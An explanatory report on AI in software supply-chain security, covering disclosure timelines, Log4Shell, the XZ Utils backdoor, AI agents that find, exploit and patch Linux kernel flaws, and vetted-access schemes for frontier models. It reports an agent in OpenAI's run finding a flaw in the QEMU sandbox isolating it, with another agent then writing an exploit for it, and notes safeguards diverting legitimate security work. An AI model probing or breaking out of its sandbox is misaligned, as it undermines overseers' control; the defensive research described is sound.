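# Frontier AI in the software supply chain and control of critical digital infrastructure

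## What is the software supply chain, and who controls it?

The software supply chain is all the code, people, tools and services involved in writing, building, distributing and updating a piece of software. Programmers usually assemble programs from existing parts, and the parts a program needs in order to work are called its dependencies. Many of these parts are open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and reuse the code. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, called open source the dominant form of software in business use and essential to the systems of hospitals, banks, telecommunications companies and transport providers. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open source projects.

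AI systems can now find security flaws in this shared code and often repair them. This matters for control of the supply chain because control consists of four powers: to find flaws, to decide which changes go into the code, to deliver those changes to running systems, and to grant or withhold the tools for any of these tasks.

### One library's path to its users

A library is ready-made code that other programs call on. One person might write a data-compression library in the evenings and publish it in a public repository, an online store that holds the code and its full history. That person is the library's maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes into an open-source project and release new versions. Anyone can propose a change, but only a maintainer can add it, and a maintainer can also refuse it or leave it waiting for a year. Maintainers can also give other people the same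 authority. Users who dislike the result can copy the code and start a rival version, but then they have to persuade everyone else to switch.

The library leaves the repository through either a package registry or a Linux distribution. A package registry is a public collection of components that developers' tools fetch by name. It generally passes on whatever the maintainer uploads, though its operators can take down a release or suspend an account. A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, bundles thousands of components into a complete operating system. It has much more control than a registry because its own packagers choose which version of the library to take, when to take it and whether to alter it. New versions usually spend time in a test edition before they reach the stable one.

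Suppose a bank's payment service depends on a software library. The bank's developers may never have chosen it, because it can arrive inside another component or a product the bank bought. The bank can test an update, delay it or block it, but if the library is inside a bought product, the bank has to wait for the seller to provide the update. If the payment service runs on a cloud provider's servers, the underlying systems may contain another copy of the library, and the provider decides when to update that copy.

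Every handover takes time. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", the period in which the original author ("upstream") has a fix ready but the suppliers who build on that code ("downstream") have not yet put it into their products. Willis argued that, for the end user, the flaw is fixed only when the update is on their device.

### When someone finds a flaw

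A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) defines it more technically as a weakness in a program's logic that adversaries can exploit to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the bank's case, that would mean reading customers' data, altering payments or stopping the service. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when someone found it or attackers first used it.

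Whoever finds a flaw in the compression library can publish it, sell it, keep it secret or tell the maintainer. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The maintainer first triages the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. A report that doesn't describe an actual vulnerability is a false positive. Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of people doing this work in industry and found that the most persistent problems were organisational. Teams had too little time and security expertise, and were often unsure who was responsible for a decision.

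A confirmed flaw normally receives a CVE, an entry with a standard number in the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The number lets the maintainer, the distribution and the bank confirm that they mean the same flaw. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, runs the list. The list is used worldwide but depends on US government funding, which nearly stopped in 2025. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed reforms, and a planned amendment would write its role in the CVE programme into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

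People have long disagreed about how long the private phase should last. Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had for over a decade let the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software, set the timetable. Project Zero uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that arrangement. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it published the details whether or not a patch existed. It defended publishing unfixed flaws partly on the grounds that it rarely had to. By July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch available to users. It also argued that attackers able to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have developed one without the report.

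From 2021, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users 30 days to install a patch before the flaw's details were published, provided the vendor had released the patch within 90 days. A patch on day 83, for example, meant publication on day 113. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days to patch it instead of 90.

The customary 90-day limit between reporting a vulnerability and publishing its details is now being shortened. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after the report regardless of when the patch came. A patch released on day 83 would therefore give users seven days before publication, instead of the previous thirty. The limit will fall to 60 days from February 2027 and to 30 from January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*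 (2026) cut the AI developer's own 90-day limit to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argued that the older norms assumed that fixes move at human speed and that two parties seldom find the same flaw independently, and that AI has made both assumptions false.

Project Zero and OpenAI also disagree about who else should learn of a flaw early. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. OpenAI has proposed sharing early when a flaw affects many products at once. Under its plan, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, distributors, hosting companies and security firms would get early notice,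 followed by governments, and maintainers would have the final say on who learns what.

### Log4Shell: one component, thousands of organisations

Log4j is a free component that keeps a record of what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a convenience feature and supplied the code, which the team reviewed and accepted. The feature contained a vulnerability, later nicknamed Log4Shell. An attacker who could get text of their choosing into the log could use it to run their own code on the machine.

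The flaw in Log4j was in publicly available code for eight years, and the volunteers who maintained the code had nobody with the right experience to review it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents, concluded that a focused review by such a person could have caught the flaw in 2013.

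On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache. Apache judged that secrecy was impractical for such widely used software, and worked on the fix in its public repository, where outsiders could watch. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a partly redacted picture of a working exploit on the social network WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm had worked out the exploit from a trial release Apache had made three days earlier, but could not confirm it. Apache brought the official release forward to 10 December. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

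The hard part was then finding where Log4j was in use. Apache, like most open-source projects, keeps no list of users, and many organisations had it buried inside products they had bought. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Meanwhile, researchers found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three further releases by the end of the year, so teams that had just finished updating had to start again.

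As far as anyone could measure, the damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. When the Board reported in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it also found that no authoritative count of attacks existed. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Apache's maintainers had done most things right, but they had no authority over the machines running their code.

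### XZ Utils: earning a maintainer's authority

Somebody deliberately put a weakness into XZ Utils, a compression library present on a great many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained the library for years, calling it an "unpaid hobby project". The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from mailing lists and the project's history.

In October 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, probably fake, began to complain on the mailing list about slow progress and to press Collin to hand over to someone new. Collin mentioned mental health problems and limited time, and said that Jia Tan had been a great help. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could put changes directly into the code, which a co-maintainer could do without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

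Nothing bad happened for another year. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into a system, among test files that reviewers had little reason to inspect, and published version 5.6.0. The downloadable package also contained a doctored script that was missing from the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would not have seen the whole attack. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on certain Linux systems without logging in.

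Debian added the new version to its "unstable" edition two days after release and to its "testing" edition the following week. Jia Tan lobbied a Fedora packager to include it as well. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the other distributions that carried it. Distributors also change the code they package, and the attack relied on a modification that Debian and Fedora had made to the remote-login program. Arch had never made that modification, so the backdoor could not reach the program there.

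On 28 March the developer Andres Freund privately warned Debian and a mailing list of distributors, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* judged soon afterwards that the backdoor had probably been found before anyone used it. According to TechTarget, the editions that companies and cloud customers mostly run, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux, SUSE Linux Enterprise and Amazon Linux, had not been compromised. Most distributions had not yet adopted the new version, or had it only in pre-release editions. Slow uptake of new versions, which prolonged the exposure to Log4Shell, limited the spread of this backdoor.

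### Who held the four powers, and why AI could move them

Before capable AI, the power to find flaws belonged to people with scarce skills and the time to use them: researchers at firms such as Google and Alibaba, intelligence services, and some criminals. Log4j's code was public, yet nobody is known to have reported its flaw for eight years. Governments could also use the law to obtain what others found. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried that China's mandatory reporting rules might give its government early knowledge of unpatched flaws, although Chinese officials told the Board that Alibaba had notified the ministry only on 13 December, after the flaw was public. If a model can search code with little effort, the skill is no longer scarce and many more parties, including attackers, can look for flaws. A flaw that one party keeps secret is then more likely to be found by another.

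Maintainers still formally decide what goes into the code, since no model can merge a change unless someone gives it permission. But AI could increase the number of reports and ready-made patches they receive. A maintainer who receives more than one person can check has to refuse some or accept them on trust, which gives the suppliers of good patches influence even if they have no formal role in the project. Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work to win Collin's trust, and AI could reduce the time and effort an attacker needs to do the same.

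Distributors, product vendors and the organisations running the software were responsible for delivering patches, and each was free to wait. Waiting was tolerable while attackers needed time to work out from a patch what it had fixed. Silvanovich now treats that time as roughly zero, which she calls an imperfect but reasonable model. On that assumption, a bank that tests each update for a month would be exposed for most of that month, and whoever can update many machines at once would gain the advantage. OpenAI has even asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to get back into systems that they own or may lawfully manage, and patch them.

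Access to advanced security tools used to depend on money. Zemlin described the most advanced capabilities as a luxury of organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams, while open-source maintainers had to manage alone. But the expertise was spread across many employers, and no single company could withdraw it. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually runs on its developer's own computers, and the developer can choose who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered the Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Such restricted access, release only to organisations that the developer or a government has approved, creates a gatekeeper that the older supply chain did not have. Zemlin welcomed the project because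 it promised maintainers the tools for free, and warned against leaving them "in the hands of the few with the cash and the headcount". The developer can control access to these capabilities only as long as no comparable open-weight model exists, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission.

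## How do AI systems find and repair vulnerabilities?

An AI system for finding vulnerabilities usually consists of a language model and ordinary software that gives the model source code, runs commands for it and stores the results. Engineers use the term "agent" for a model that plans and carries out a task in this way. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) divided the work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, proving that it is real, writing a patch, and checking the patch. They collected more than 50,000 sources and concluded that by November 2026 agents had done all four on real software without human intervention.

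Automated bug-hunting is older than language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records any crashes. A static analyser searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Both tools produce long lists of candidates, many of them false positives. People had to sort through these, prove which flaws were real and write the fixes. Language models can now do much of that work, since they can read code and compare what it does with what its author seems to have intended.

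### The steps from source code to patch

The bank's payment service depends on a compression library. Suppose each compressed file begins with the size of its unpacked data, and the library reserves that much memory before unpacking it. If nothing checks the stated size, a file with a false size could make the library fail.

An agent first has to decide where to look. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has about 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and having a strong model read them all closely would be expensive. A quick first pass is fairly easy to automate because risky code often does recognisable things, such as opening files from strangers, reading network messages or checking passwords. But mistakes in this pass are hard to notice, because flaws in skipped files don't appear in the results.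 In *DRISHTI*, Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran (2026) used Claude models to audit open-source 5G cores, the software that registers phones on a mobile network and connects them, with people setting the priorities. They put code that an attacker could reach before logging in ahead of code behind a login, and left out areas where others had already published a CVE.

People used to do more of the work of choosing which code to examine, because models could handle only small pieces. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) described how OpenAI's o3 model found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Heelan thought the model had a reasonable chance of helping with a problem that fitted into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Newer systems get round this limit by splitting a large program into pieces and giving each to a separate agent.

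Next the agent forms a hypothesis, for example that the compression library never checks the stated size. Models do this well and cheaply, but missing context makes their hypotheses unreliable. The check may be in another file or in the program that calls the library, in which case the hypothesis is wrong. When Ramachandran and colleagues searched one 5G library for a single dangerous pattern, they got 89 matches, of which 45 were real instances within the scope of the audit. They argue that candidates are no longer scarce. They cite Google, which in April 2026 cut its rewards for simpler bugs in Chrome and Android because AI had made them easier to find, and two months later shipped 429 security fixes in one Chrome release.

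The agent then tests the suspicion in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can crash and reset safely. It builds the library, feeds it a file with a false size and watches what happens. This step suits automation because the result is usually clear and little is lost when an attempt fails. Lbath and colleagues use the term "proof of vulnerability" for an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Some flaws are harder to show, such as a missing permission check, which causes no crash, so the agent has to work out what the program should have refused. Some software is also hard to set up. A 5G core, for example, does little that can be tested until a simulated phone and radio network are attached to it. A test may therefore fail because the agent built it wrongly, even if the flaw is real.

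Several confirmed reports may describe the same flaw. If three functions in a library rely on the same unchecked number, an agent may report three vulnerabilities that a single fix would remove. Matching similar reports is easy, but deciding whether they have the same cause requires understanding the code. Duplicates from other people are harder to detect, because an agent cannot see their private reports. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

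Severity depends on facts that are often missing from the code. The flaw in the compression library is serious if the bank unpacks files sent by customers, but matters very little if it unpacks only its own backups. An agent can trace outside input through the program to the faulty line, but it may not know how people configure and use the software. In June 2026, OpenAI still relied on people for much of this work when it sent findings to open-source projects. It said that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives". Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed severity before maintainers received the findings.

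Finally, the agent writes a patch, rebuilds the program and runs the proof of vulnerability again, which should now fail. It also runs the project's existing tests to see whether the change broke anything. This is easy to automate where a project has good tests. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and many older projects have few tests.

The share of reports that maintainers can confirm varies widely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while the encryption library wolfSSL confirmed 97%. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by this share, known as precision, because every delivered report can be checked. Nobody can count the flaws a system missed in real software, so high precision doesn't mean the code is free of flaws.

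### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

The largest public example of the whole process is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. The kernel controls everything else on the machine, so a flaw in it can give an ordinary user "root" access, the full powers of an administrator. Security researchers call this local privilege escalation, "local" because the attacker already needs some access, such as a normal account. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reported that one run validated 948 such flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million.

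*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how OpenAI split the work of finding and repairing vulnerabilities among several kinds of agent. Scout agents picked out the code most worth auditing, and analyst agents read it for suspicious logic. Triage agents started virtual machines to check whether the suspected bugs were real. Other agents then tried to turn the confirmed bugs into working exploits, and the system drafted patches for people to review.

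The scouts narrowed the Linux kernel to 5,034 sections of code, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives most of the later counts.

| Stage of the run | Number |
|---|---|
| Stretches of code selected | 5,034 |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Suspected flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
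| Working exploits that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Flaws with a fix in the kernel after ten days | 61 |

About a quarter of the suspected flaws were dropped during testing. OpenAI compared the exploit variants and the fixes they needed, and found that roughly a fifth of the working exploits were different routes to a flaw that another exploit already used.

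Some accounts, including OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), put the number of vulnerabilities found at 1,724. This is higher than the 948 in OpenAI's own summary because it includes bugs that agents could reproduce but could not turn into root access. For 291 flaws, the agents instead showed that the kernel would leak information. The 1,724 may also include duplicates, since OpenAI counted distinct flaws only after the exploit stage. OpenNET says the agents closely examined 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel, which is consistent with the total of about 40 million. The scouts chose that 7% because it looked risky, so multiplying 948 by fourteen would not give a sound estimate for the whole kernel.

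The average cost was $1,279 per exploitable flaw, including failed attempts. This figure covers use of the model at OpenAI's commercial rates but excludes the cost of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. OpenNET notes that hacking competitions pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. Although a prize is not the same as a production cost, the gap suggests how much scarcer such work was when only experts could do it.

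The price has also fallen quickly. In July 2026 an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found and exploited 166 distinct kernel flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. In June OpenAI had reported only 24 exploits of this type (The Hacker News, 2026), though that figure came from a general list of early results, not a comparable run. The October run found more than five times as many flaws as the July run, even though kernel developers had had three more months to fix them. Unless most of those flaws were new, the July model missed hundreds of existing ones. If one model finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that a stronger model would find none.

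OpenAI ran its tests on a standard Linux distribution with the usual protections switched on. Results differed on the hardened version of Linux that entrants attack in Google's kernelCTF competition, which has fewer exposed parts. There, 21 of the root exploits and 25 of the information leaks worked. The number of dangerous flaws on a server therefore depends heavily on how its owner has set it up. Even 21 is a lot for kernelCTF, where human and other entrants had demonstrated 26 root exploits in all of 2026.

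The run also exposed a problem with its own isolation. One agent's tests kept crashing, and it traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that simulated the test machine. It included the flaw in its report, and an agent at the next stage wrote an exploit for it. Anyone who runs such a system has to assume that the virtual machine software that isolates the agents also has flaws.

After the ten days that the run and its analysis took, the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, so Leong's statement that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 loopholes is too generous. Developers were preparing patches for another 43 flaws and discussing 299 in public, Radar Digital reported. If the three groups don't overlap, the other 545 flaws had not reached any of these stages. OpenNET says that a person checked every exploit and patch, and by the time of publication OpenAI had sent the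 maintainers hundreds of reports with proposed fixes, the most critical first. It was handling the rest with partners in Patch the Planet, its support programme for open-source projects.

Even the 61 is not a count of accepted AI patches, because kernel developers had independently found and fixed some of the same flaws. Ten days is also very short for a project of this size. The numbers show that the system could produce patches much faster than kernel developers could take them in, but not how many of the patches were correct.

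### From the AI Cyber Challenge to Mythos Preview

Much of this approach developed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted artificial vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, and the finalists' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, at an average cost of $152 per task. Because the organisers knew where the flaws were, they could measure what the systems missed, which is impossible in ordinary code. The $152 is not comparable with OpenAI's $1,279, because the Linux agents had to find flaws nobody had planted and build exploits that gave full control.

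AI systems also improved at working on real software during the competition. In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps set by a person, such as drafting a fix for a scanner alert. Later that year, Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days in real code. By mid-2025, an agent called XBOW was working without human help, and the companies that received its reports judged 72% of the 886 closed ones to be genuine. AI systems began patching without human help in October 2025. That month, OpenAI offered finding and patching together as a product, and *Introducing Aardvark* described an agent that found flaws, confirmed them and helped fix them. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026.

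Earlier models could already find vulnerabilities by themselves, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, stood out for its success with code that experts and fuzzers had searched for years. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Independent firms later assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Lbath and colleagues count this as the first time any system had matched expert precision on such heavily audited code.

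Finding old bugs does not by itself prove a leap in AI capability, however, because anyone with a capable model and some patience could evidently have found plenty of them. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told a security conference in 2026 that he had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to find several serious flaws in the Linux kernel, including one that had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said, as quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

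Mythos Preview could also write complex exploits. Anthropic reported that the model combined four vulnerabilities into one working attack on a web browser, and took full control of a FreeBSD file server without logging in. It said people without security training could also get such results from the model. Lbath and colleagues note that Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for the browser flaws behind them within hours.

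Success in any one attempt was still uncommon. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, the part of a browser that processes web pages, Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 14% of attempts. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, did so in 12% of 410 attempts. A low success rate can still be useful when attempts are cheap enough to repeat. If every attempt had an independent 14% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 78% of the time. In practice, some flaws are probably exploited on the first attempt and others never are, so repetition is likely to help less than this.

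### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) presents tools meant to go beyond finding vulnerabilities and automate patching from end to end. Success is much harder to measure for patching than for discovery, because one crashing input proves that a flaw exists, but no test can try every possible input to confirm that the flaw is gone.

A patch for the compression library could fail in at least two ways. Suppose the agent finds the line where the program crashes and adds an instruction to stop just before it whenever the memory looks damaged. The file that proved the flaw no longer causes a crash, and all the existing tests pass. But the library still uses the false size, so another function that relies on the same number is as vulnerable as before. A different patch might refuse any file above a certain size, which would remove the flaw but also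 reject some valid files from the bank's customers. Lbath and colleagues therefore count a patch as correct only if it removes the underlying cause without breaking the software, and if the maintainer or another independent check confirms this.

Kumushi, a repair system that Ramachandran and colleagues discuss, provides some of the best evidence that ordinary tests miss differences in patch quality. Its developers tried to improve an AI's patches by first identifying the functions most likely to contain the cause of a flaw, then compared the system with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ projects. Three automatic checks, all of which replayed inputs known to trigger the flaws, found no statistically significant difference between the two, but expert reviewers who read the patches preferred Kumushi's in 63.6% of cases. If the experts had no real preference,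 a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 150 times.

Kumushi's developers read through the patches and identified nine ways of fixing a symptom, such as guarding only the place where the program crashed or hiding the damaged data. A preference for one patch doesn't make the other one wrong, so the 63.6% can't be turned into an error rate. But the study does undermine the practice of comparing repair systems by the share of patches that pass, because two systems can get the same score while one of them leaves more flaws in place.

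People write incomplete patches too. An older study of 4,080 security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. Researchers found 18 more incomplete patches, in 15 projects, while scoring agents on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. Agents taking the benchmark must write an input that triggers a flaw somebody has already fixed. The incomplete patches were the projects' own, and they had stayed in place until an agent happened to produce an input that got past them. Agents may prove as useful for checking old patches as for writing new ones.

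Ramachandran and colleagues audited published fixes in the same way. They re-read a patch for a CVE in free5GC, an open-source 5G core, from the position of the original attacker. The patch stopped the crash. It was also meant to add a second check as a further layer of defence, but two coding errors prevented that check from running before a device had logged in, which was when it was needed. Small tests against the released version confirmed this. The failure would not have shown in the program's normal behaviour.

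The same team had earlier mistaken a repeated bug in a free5GC library for a single flaw. It wrote up and patched one faulty place, then saw that the program still behaved badly under load. The same bug turned out to occur at 45 places in the library. The team withdrew its account and added a step to its method, in which someone checks whether a bug belongs to a wider class before anyone starts on the fix. A patching agent that receives one report and one proof of vulnerability is unlikely to make this check unless its designers require it.

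By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent. Linux maintainers merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing kernel fixes to older versions, though adapting a known fix is easier than inventing one. In another programme, maintainers merged 69% of the patches. A merge is better evidence than a passed test because someone with authority over the code found the change acceptable. But a merged fix can still be incomplete, as the projects' own 18 failures show. Merge rates also depend on how carefully people select and edit the patches they submit.

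The most impressive figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching system for selected partners, where organisations later rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. This is good evidence that the patches seldom broke anything important, because people reverse a change when something stops working. It is weaker evidence that the patches removed the vulnerabilities, because nobody has a reason to roll back a patch that hides a symptom without disrupting anything. A better test would have a separate team attack a random sample of the repaired programs some months later.

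AI systems score lower on benchmarks. On one set of real CVEs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired between 81% and 84%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 80%, so the choice of model made little difference. On another benchmark, a language model without tools to test its changes sometimes added new vulnerabilities.

One remedy is to have a second AI check the patch. In one benchmark of real fixes, a language model's verdicts matched those of a careful human reader in 85% of cases. At that rate, the model would disagree with a careful reader on about 142 of 948 patches, and its user wouldn't know which ones. It could also make the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the patch, particularly if both came from the same developer and were trained on the same examples. Of the four tasks that Lbath and colleagues surveyed, checking patches has the least evidence, and most of it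 comes from companies reporting on their own systems.

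## Who decides which defenders may use the strongest models?

The companies that develop the strongest models largely decide who may use them for security work. In April 2026 Anthropic picked a few dozen organisations. By December it was running an application scheme with published conditions, similar to the one OpenAI had started in February. Both companies also sell models to the general public, with safeguards that block some security work.

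### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners that could use it for defensive work. They included the three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and four companies that sell hardware or chips (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom). The other two were the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Members could scan both their own code and open-source code.

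Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The credits can be spent only on Anthropic's model. The donations, which open-source organisations could spend on people, were one twenty-fifth as large. Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

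On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any member's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

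Outsiders know only some of the members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined. In iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Australian organisations were taking part but would not name them, although members were free to disclose their participation.

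A small bank would not pass Anthropic's test, because few people outside the bank depend on code it wrote. It could still benefit if the maintainers of the compression library in its payment service had access, found a flaw and fixed it. But nobody else will scan the code the bank wrote for its own use, so lack of access matters more for private code than for shared components. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, the project reached at most one in a thousand of them.

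### From invitation to application

Organisations spent the two months after the April announcement lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Its safeguards send some security requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might also divert some legitimate security work.

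A week earlier, Anthropic had said that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It said safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. With Fable 5, it accepted less precise safeguards.

The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic had released alongside it. By August, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that defenders could use the model's security abilities through partner companies' products, and that Anthropic had set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source developers.

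In October Anthropic reorganised its vetting scheme for security professionals into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December 2026.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
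| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Nobody needs approval to use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws or triage security alerts. The scheme is for people whose work the safeguards interrupt, such as those who want to prove that an exploit works. Individual applicants need a paid subscription and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts. For the two higher tiers, they must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

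Every tier includes the Mythos models, so an individual open-source maintainer who passes an identity check can use a successor to the model that Anthropic restricted to about 50 organisations in April. The maintainer would, however, have more safeguards in place than a professional testing team.

Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review other applicants for this tier. Anthropic believes most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, and running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation.

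The grounds for rejecting applicants are less exact. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that an organisation may be ineligible if its main business is not defence or if Anthropic can't confirm its identity. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities to another use or force the organisation to give up its access.

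These conditions don't exclude any country by name or set an explicit rule about foreign ownership. A company whose government can demand access to private systems could presumably fail the last condition, but the wording leaves that decision to Anthropic. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, stated that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's later conditions contain no such general limit, but the company said it was still working with the US government to make more organisations in the United States and abroad eligible for Specialized Access.

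### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI started with a wider group. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. At that stage, OpenAI trained its models to refuse plainly malicious requests and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these measures could get in the way of legitimate security work. Teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

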